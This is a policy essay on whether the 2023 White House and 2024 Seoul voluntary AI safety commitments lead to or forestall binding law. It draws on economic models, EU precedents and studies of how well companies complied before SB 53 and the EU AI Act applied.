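# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments as Stepping Stones Toward Binding Law

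## What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to develop it with care. No law requires these promises, and no regulator can punish a company merely for breaking one. Seven American companies made the first of the two best-known sets at the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the second at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

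Many supporters of these pledges expected them to become law. This expectation, the ratchet hypothesis, is that voluntary pledges tend to become enforceable rules and that those rules are then hard to undo. Sceptics argue that a pledge can instead forestall a law, because legislators who already have a promise feel less need for a statute. Others suspect that public worry about AI causes both pledges and laws, and that neither produces the other. Any test of these views has to start from the wording of the pledges, since a later law counts as a pledge made binding only if it covers something the companies had promised.

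### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means running vast amounts of data through a model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the companies promised in both 2023 and 2024 to protect the weights from theft.

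Lawmakers need a test that lets a company know in advance whether it counts as a frontier developer. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and set a threshold above which legal duties begin. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to reach it. Most of the law's duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

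Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for a model's capability because more compute generally yields a more capable model, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, lists other advantages: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, a company can estimate it before building the model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. The report also warns that compute is a poor guide to risk because it doesn't account for how widely people use a model or for what purpose. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The group projected about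 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Neither set of pledges contains a compute figure. The drafters instead described the models they meant by comparing them with other models. In the spring of 2024, no model in Epoch AI's data had yet crossed the compute threshold that California later set.

A safety framework is a company's document setting out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a document that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The company names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if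 a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

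This document is called a frontier AI framework in California law and a safety and security framework in the EU's code of practice. It is the main link between the pledges and the laws. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly uses the frameworks to hold companies to account, but they judge the current ones too vague for that purpose.

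### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The Biden White House published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), grouped under safety, security and trust.

Two concern safety. The companies promised "red-teaming", meaning that their own staff and outside experts would attack a model deliberately to find out what harm it could do. They agreed to give significant attention to several dangers:

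- help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- control of physical systems
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

The companies also promised to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so.

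On security, the companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, by limiting access to staff whose jobs required it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.

The remaining four commitments come under trust. The companies would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images, along with tools for checking whether a piece came from their own systems. This commitment did not cover text. They would publish a report on every significant new public model, covering its capabilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on matters such as fairness. They would prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Finally, they would build AI to help with major social problems such as climate change, cancer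 and cyber threats.

Some of these promises bind companies more firmly than others. Anyone can check whether a company has a bounty programme or has published a report, but it is much harder to say what would break a promise to "prioritize" research or to support work on climate change. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they scored the signatories by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own.

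The promises about particular models also had a narrow scope. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which the drafters illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. This excluded every model then on the market, as well as any new model that only equalled GPT-4. The drafters did not explain how to measure power or who would measure it.

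Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were competing to build the most powerful model, so the model-specific promises in the July text might never have applied to them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so a company well behind the leaders would still be committed to red-teaming its next flagship and publishing a report on it. Other parts of the September text are softer than the July version. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations, and companies had to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

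Apple joined last. The White House (2024) announced its signature on 26 July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

### A promise with an end date

According to the preamble to the July 2023 commitments, the companies intended to keep them in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The September version contains the same words, and OpenAI reprinted them on its website.

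So the parties wrote the expectation of a law into the pledge. Elsewhere in the July document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. In September, the White House (2023) described them as an "important bridge to government action", with an executive order in preparation and bipartisan legislation to come. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the first signing, likewise described the pledges as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he would build on the pledges.

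This is the best textual evidence for the ratchet hypothesis, but it has limits. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments going, which is weaker than promising to. They did not promise to support any law, although Microsoft separately came out for a licensing regime for highly capable models. The drafters did not set a date by which regulation should arrive or specify whose regulation would count, so a company might argue that a state or European law had covered substantially the same issues and ended its commitment. If no law ever came, the pledge would remain the only arrangement in place, which is what sceptics of voluntary commitments fear.

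### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the second set of commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The White House list also ended at sixteen companies, but only nine of them were among the first Seoul signatories. Seoul added xAI and, for the first time, companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The official web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025),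 a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two parts. In the first, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House commitments, in places word for word. Within ten months, an American pledge had become an international statement of good practice, but it had gained no legal force.

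The second layer was new to most of the signatories. It consists of eight numbered paragraphs, and its centre is a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
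2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them.
3. It explains how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by securing the weights.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the line. "In the extreme", where no safeguard can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

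Step four goes well beyond the White House text, in which the companies promised to test models and report on them but did not promise to hold any back. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, singled it out for praise. How much it restricts a company depends on step two, however, because each company sets its own thresholds. Companies should define these with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. But no government has to approve a threshold, and two companies may set very different ones for the same danger.

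The companies agreed to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the only promise in either document with a deadline. The companies could change their approach later if they explained why in public. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

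The Seoul text's definition of frontier AI changes as the technology advances. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it includes models that only equal them, which the White House wording of July 2023 excluded.

The Seoul text does not say that the commitments last until regulation arrives, but people the UK government quoted alongside it expected regulation as well. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the pledge. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The British government was more guarded. In *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly reported asking the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The spokesperson's reply, that the agreements "speak for themselves", did not mention legislation.

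### No penalty, no inspector, no duty of proof

A company that broke either set of promises faced no fine or other sanction, and no one had the job of checking compliance. O'Brien and Miller pointed out in July 2023 that some of the White House commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine schemes for governing frontier AI, including state bills and the EU code, and puts the Seoul commitments as one of the two lightest. CSIS suggests this is probably because the commitments were negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

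The companies did not have to prove that they had complied. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required them to publish anything, so outsiders might never learn how well a company guarded its model weights. In Seoul, the signatories agreed to demonstrate their good conduct by publishing a safety framework, but publishing a plan does not show that a company follows it. To ensure that companies follow their plans, the Seoul text relies on "internal accountability and governance frameworks", which each company would design, staff and review itself.

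## How a pledge could lead to a law, and how it could prevent one

The ratchet hypothesis is that pledges lead to rules and that those rules last. A law can follow a pledge without being caused by it, so the first claim is true only if a pledge makes an enforceable rule on the same subject more likely than it would otherwise have been.

In 2023 and 2024, the people who designed the first safety frameworks argued that voluntary pledges could lead to binding laws. They said very little about whether pledges could also prevent such laws.

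### The case for pledges as a prototype

The earliest full statement of the argument that pledges could lead to law is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September under the group's old name, ARC Evals. "Responsible scaling policy" was the original term for a safety framework. The group argued that companies could adopt such policies quickly, and that running the tests and fixing what went wrong would give the world "practice" for later rules. Those rules might include industry standards, outside audits, national regulation and international enforcement. METR did not expect lawmakers to copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves. It thought lawmakers would do better if they had working practices to start from and experienced people to hire.

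A month later METR rewrote its opening. The September version, which survives on a web forum as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and expressed hope that they would not be "unduly burdensome". The October version warns that voluntary commitments will probably not contain the risks and says METR doesn't intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. According to a note on the page, readers had worried that METR would seem to be offering such a substitute, so the fear that the frameworks could forestall regulation is almost as old as the frameworks themselves.

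Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before METR's essay, and credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. The policy sorts models into "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each level. If the safeguards fall behind, the company has to pause the training of more powerful models. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and that this would start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because solving them would allow further development. It also hoped policymakers would find the document useful.

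Anthropic's chief executive went further that November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he called these policies a prototype for regulation and said they were not a substitute for it. He described Anthropic's own policy as a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect, and he did not want governments to write it into law. He said they should instead take the best elements of several companies' policies and turn them into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

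Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credited with much of the idea's content, made the causal claim most directly. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that adopting the policies now "increases the probability of effective regulation", and would have had "significant reservations" about them if the opposite were true. Christiano argued that the policies would provide information about existing practice that could justify a rule, make serious precautions seem legitimate, and help build the procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation need. Christiano disclaimed expertise in policy and relied partly on the impressions of people who had it. Christiano had also mostly seen voluntary policies discussed where the likely alternative was less action, so there was no imminent law for a pledge to prevent.

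A year later Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR to develop the idea, put dates on the process in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise based on a capability threshold, with a delay to development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky offered an example timeline:

1. For one or two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups publish voluntary commitments, while those that already have them learn which procedures are practical.
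2. After that, formal industry standards and outside audits become more important.
3. Perhaps as soon as two years from the start, policymakers can write regulations based on the commitments that have proved workable.

California passed SB 53 only a year after the paper appeared, so at least one legislature did not wait for the standards and audits that Karnofsky had placed first. Karnofsky was also not neutral, having disclosed in *We're not ready*, a 2023 post about the same policies, a marriage to Anthropic's president and, through it, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't refute the argument, but both companies had a stake in what kind of regulation followed.

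### Five steps from promise to statute

None of these writers set out the whole chain of causes. Put together, their arguments supply most of it, and each link can break.

A pledge can lead to a law by giving legislators wording to work from. A bill on frontier AI has to define dangerous capabilities and adequate safeguards, and amending a company's published definitions is easier than writing new ones. Christiano expected published policies to become a focal point for debate, because critics could point to specific failings and argue for something stronger. But Stelling and colleagues found the current frameworks too vague for holding companies to account, and a legislature that copied the frameworks' wording would enact equally vague duties.

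Companies then build the practice and show that it is feasible. Karnofsky's main example, a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, shows what this involves. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give people without relevant expertise basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers can instead have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or record which questions novices put to a human expert and see whether the model answers them as well as the expert does. The most common and cheapest approach is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these easier tasks probably can't coach a novice through making a weapon.

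It makes sense to find out which of these tests are informative before a law requires one. Amodei reported spending 10 to 20 per cent of his working time over three months on Anthropic's policy, while a co-founder spent half. Once one company has done such work, its competitors will find it harder to persuade a legislature that it is impossible. But experience may also show that a promise is impractical, and Anthropic has since reassessed its own policy.

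The third link is commercial. A company that has already paid for tests and safeguards would pay little more if a law required them, while a rival that promised nothing would pay the full cost, so the first company may want the law. Firms outside AI have behaved this way. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, uses a formal model to work out when firms seek stricter standards for their own products, and finds that they can obtain them by supplying scientific information strategically. AI developers are well placed to do the same because they know more about their models than any regulator does.

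METR's essay contains a version of this motive. It suggests an escape clause in case cautious developers slow down while incautious ones race ahead. A company could keep scaling up its models despite inadequate safeguards if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptable and had exhausted its other options, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". A company that adopted this clause would have to lobby for a law before setting its promise aside.

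Uneven compliance then gives legislators a reason to act. Christiano thought it unlikely that every developer would adopt a voluntary policy or that anyone would oversee the policies adequately. Karnofsky added that any given capability becomes cheaper to produce over time, which brings in more developers and makes them less likely to all follow the same practices. Legislators would then see from the laggards and broken promises what a voluntary system can't do. This conflicts in part with the feasibility step, which requires some companies to comply well enough to prove that the practice works, because the case for a statute would be weaker if every company kept its word.

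The last step is that repeal becomes hard, which the proponents do little to explain. The usual reasons are political. By the time anyone proposes repeal, companies have hired compliance staff, a regulator has a budget and a mission to defend, and the firms that supported the law want their competitors to stay bound by it. Repealing a statute also takes a legislative majority, whereas a president acting alone can revoke an executive order. A pledge that becomes only an executive order therefore gains much less protection.

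Even if all five steps work, the result may be a poor law. One reader replied to Christiano that Anthropic had invented its own risk management framework while ignoring more comprehensive established practices. The reader argued that lobbying governments to enforce this framework would make matters worse, because the public would think AI was safe while the companies kept scaling. The reader called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. CSIS later found that state bills close to industry practice had passed while the most demanding ones had failed. This is consistent with the reader's complaint, but also with sensible learning from experience.

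### How a pledge can forestall a law

Economists worked out how voluntary action could forestall a law long before AI companies made any pledges. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats politics as a market that consumers can enter at a cost. To win a law that reduces pollution, consumers have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. They will do this only if the improvement they expect from the law is worth more to them than the cost of the campaign.

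Firms can take advantage of that cost by acting first. If they cut some pollution voluntarily, consumers have less to gain from a law, and at some point the remaining gain no longer justifies a campaign. The firms can reach that point while cutting less than the law would have required. They deter a campaign by making consumers better off, whereas in ordinary models of competition an established firm deters a newcomer by making entry less rewarding, for instance by building so much capacity that prices would collapse if the newcomer entered.

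A pledge that prevents a law isn't necessarily bad for the public. Consumers who decide not to campaign get part of what they wanted without paying for a campaign, and they could still have organised if that had suited them better. The argument is weaker when people misjudge how much a pledge delivers. People who overestimate a company's safety work will give up on campaigning too soon, and outsiders find it hard to check what AI companies do.

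Maxwell and colleagues also studied data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when membership rose. This supports the first half of the theory, that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it doesn't by itself show that their restraint prevented one.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists and boycotts to a model of self-regulation. The effect of self-regulation then depends on whether a regulator is present. Without one, activists boycott a firm to make it regulate itself, and the possibility of self-regulation helps them and hurts the firm. With an active regulator, the firm regulates itself to avoid public rules, while activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. The journal version concludes that the possibility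 of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. This delay is easy to overlook if one asks only whether a law eventually passed.

The most direct evidence that pledges reduce the demand for laws comes from experiments in environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how three groups that demand environmental regulation responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were voters, activists (studied with help from the conservation organisation Audubon) and government officials. Relatively modest programmes made all three less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. "Preempt" in the title means forestall, not the displacement of state law by federal law, as in American legal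 usage.

The result for officials matters most here because it means a pledge can forestall a law without fooling an inattentive public. The finding about industry-wide programmes is also a problem for the ratchet hypothesis, because a pledge that every company signs is the most reassuring kind and leaves no unbound rivals for the signatories to complain about. The White House commitments of July 2023 came close to being industry-wide, since the seven signatories included most of the leading American developers.

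Still, the experiments measured what people wanted, and legislatures don't always act on that. The experiments also concerned regulation much stricter than the voluntary programme, so they are weaker evidence about a law that only makes the programme compulsory. Public opinion might also move the other way. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) studied corporate practices such as selling cage-free eggs and proposed two hypotheses. Support for a law might fall after companies act, because people think the private sector is dealing with the problem, or it might rise.

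A pledge may also have little effect because a law was never available. Many economists had treated voluntary agreements between governments and firms as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presented a more general model, in which such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax. The government typically offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet its goals. If the White House commitments were an agreement of this kind, the absence of a federal law would reflect only Congress's unwillingness to pass one, and the pledge would be a result of that unwillingness rather than the reason no law passed.

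### One company, two laws

The same company can use a pledge to avoid one law and later support another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer fears a strict law that would cost it $100 million. It puts the chance that the law passes at 40 per cent, so the expected cost is $40 million. It can sign a pledge that would cost $10 million to keep, and it thinks signing would reduce the chance of the law to 25 per cent. Assume that keeping the pledge would not reduce the cost of the strict law.

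If it signs, it expects to pay $10 million for the pledge and $25 million for the law, or $35 million in all. Signing saves it $5 million. More generally, a pledge is worth signing for this reason alone if

cost of the pledge < fall in the chance of the law × cost of the law.

Here the right-hand side is 15 per cent of $100 million, or $15 million. If the pledge reduced the chance of the law by only five percentage points, the right-hand side would be $5 million, and the company would do better not to sign.

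Two years later, the company has spent $6 million of the $10 million on tests and security and has yet to spend the other $4 million. The legislature has dropped the strict law and is considering a milder one that would require every developer to do what the pledge describes. The milder law would cost the company another $2 million for filings and lawyers. A competitor that never signed would have to spend $12 million, and the company expects to gain $5 million in profit when that competitor raises its prices or delays a product. If the company was going to keep its pledge anyway, the law would leave it $3 million better off.

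But suppose the company had been planning to drop the pledge quietly and save the remaining $4 million. The law would prevent that saving, turning the $3 million gain into a $1 million loss. Past spending therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will support a law, because it may still want the freedom to stop. A law that exempted the competitor would also remove the commercial motive for supporting it. Companies that back a bill matching their own pledge give some evidence that they mean to keep it, though they may also be trying to prevent stricter rules.

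### A common cause

A pledge may change very little about what legislators do, although both the ratchet and forestalling assume that it matters. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed the public and politicians in many countries at once, and the same small group of experts was ready to advise both companies and governments. The alarm and the advice could have led to both pledges and laws, with pledges coming first because a company can sign a document faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

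The early history of safety frameworks supports this account. By October 2023, METR could link to discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and by Anthropic. No company had yet built a record under such a policy, so the two politicians can't have been responding to evidence that it worked. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the idea and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy*, an article on proposals to regulate AI before harm occurs, names METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government among the pioneers of if-then commitments. Karnofsky himself worked with METR on the concept, encouraged companies to adopt it and then recommended it to policymakers.

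A law and a pledge could overlap this much because both came from the same advice. CSIS describes the growing agreement on how to govern frontier AI as the product of a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which leaves room for influence in both directions. Even if the advice was shared, the pledge could still have helped bring about the law. The experts may have asked companies for pledges because they thought this would make a law easier to pass, and they may have been right. Distinguishing the two explanations requires finding something in the law or its history that the shared advice can't explain, such as a legislator citing what companies had done under the pledge.

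### Two European precedents

In the European car industry, a broken pledge led to a law. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. The European Commission accepted the promise in place of a binding limit but warned that it would consider legislation if the industry fell short. In 2008 the average new car still emitted about 154 grams. The Commission had already decided that the voluntary approach would fail, and in 2009 the EU adopted a regulation with a target of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Carmakers that missed it had to pay for every excess gram on every car sold, at rates rising from €5 for the first gram to €95 for each gram beyond the third. The regulation kept the pledge's measure, average emissions across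 new cars. The EU later tightened the target to 95 grams, although in 2025 it gave carmakers more time by letting them average their results over three years. Supporters of the ratchet can cite the regulation as evidence, though sceptics can reply that carmakers first spent eleven years under a promise instead of a limit, which is the kind of delay that Egorov and Harstad's model predicts.

The EU's code on disinformation gained legal weight without becoming law. Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed the first version in 2018. After the Commission criticised the results, a larger group signed a stronger version in June 2022. Later that year the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the disinformation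 code as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Platforms can still decline to sign, but those that sign must have outside auditors check whether they keep their commitments, and regulators can treat compliance as a sign that a platform is managing its risks. Under this arrangement, known as co-regulation, the statute sets a broad duty and the code describes one way to meet it. The approaching legal status also gave companies a reason to promise less. Twitter left the code in 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the commitments on fact-checking before the change took effect.

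### Four tests

These precedents suggest four questions to ask of any AI law that seems to have grown out of a pledge.

The first is whether the legal duty matches something the companies promised. A law requiring developers to publish a safety framework matches the Seoul commitments, but a law about children's use of chatbots doesn't, even if it binds the same companies. The match should also include the demanding parts of the promise, since a legislature could require companies to publish a framework but still let them release a model that exceeds their own limits.

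The test of cause is whether the record shows that lawmakers drew on the pledge. Good evidence would be a bill, committee report or official statement that cites the pledge, or statutory wording that repeats its unusual details. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the pledge would also come first if a common cause had produced both it and the law. The car regulation passes this test easily, since the Commission gave the carmakers' failure to keep their promise as its reason for proposing the regulation.

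A rule has force only if someone is responsible for finding violations and the penalty is large enough to affect a company's decisions. A $1 million fine would not deter a company that could save $4 million by breaking the rule, unless the company also feared for its reputation. Where a code remains voluntary, as with disinformation, the penalty has to be for breaching the broader duty in the statute behind it.

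The permanence test is whether the rule has lasted. It takes the longest to apply, and it is the only one that tests the ratchet's second claim. A rule passes if it has survived a change of government or a serious attempt at repeal, but one that took effect a few months ago is too new to judge. A rule can also weaken without formal repeal if legislators delay a deadline or narrow a definition, or if a regulator stops bringing cases.

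## Whether the companies kept their promises before any law applied

The ratchet hypothesis predicts that a law is most likely when companies have kept some promises and broken others, because legislators can then copy an existing practice and also have a reason to act. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The companies' conduct before these laws applied is the clearest evidence of how far a pledge alone constrains them.

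### What the White House signatories could show

In the fullest check of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point on a question if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had taken the action described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

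The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| White House commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
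| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with major social problems | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The highest average score is inflated because half the signatories made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks anyway. This added four points out of 30, or 13 percentage points, to each of those companies' totals. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

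At the other end, eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks. The paper's text lists Palantir among the eleven, but one of its charts gives Palantir a perfect score, which raises the average in that chart to 23 per cent.

Within a single commitment, companies kept the easier parts. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell a product, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list. They were also the only two with agreements to share non-public information with the US government's AI Safety Institute.

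The study's main limitation is that it measures only what companies disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may have done the work without publishing anything. This problem is probably worst for model weights, because companies have commercial reasons to guard them and a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. The 17 per cent is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept this promise, but only weak evidence of careless security. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67 per cent, which suggests that the others could safely have disclosed more.

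Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. It should fit the company's role, so that a firm with no models of its own doesn't promise to protect model weights. The public should be able to verify compliance, for instance through a report six months after signing. The report should also cover whether the company changed anything because of the pledge, which the study could not establish.

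### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a company has published one. Three of the first sixteen signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a framework when they signed in May 2024, as METR noted that August. Google DeepMind had published its framework only days before the summit.

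The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The following month METR (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks. Ten were original signatories: the three early ones, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the pledge just before the summit. That left six of the original sixteen without a framework for severe risks: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

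The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test by asking whether each company had fulfilled every part of the promise. It found that ten of the sixteen had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that the group's tracker showed six companies complying fully, four complying partially and six falling short. These totals fit METR's list, in which ten companies produced a document around the deadline and six produced none that met the description.

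In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework, nor had 01.AI and MiniMax, two of the later signatories. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

xAI finished its framework in August 2025, six months late. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version dropped them. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues.

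The companies that did not publish faced no visible consequences. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the Paris programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised to publish by then. The governments that had secured the promise in Seoul thus left a watchdog and a research nonprofit to count which companies had kept it.

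### What the frameworks commit a company to

A company could meet the deadline with a document that promised very little. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who inside the company is responsible. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving less credit for a phrase such as "we may consider" than for a firm promise.

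One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the greatest harm it is willing to accept. For biological weapons, this could be a number of deaths. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on this criterion because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Almost none described a way of finding dangers that weren't already on their lists.

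Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and includes practices that were not in the Seoul text, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it broke two-thirds of its promises.

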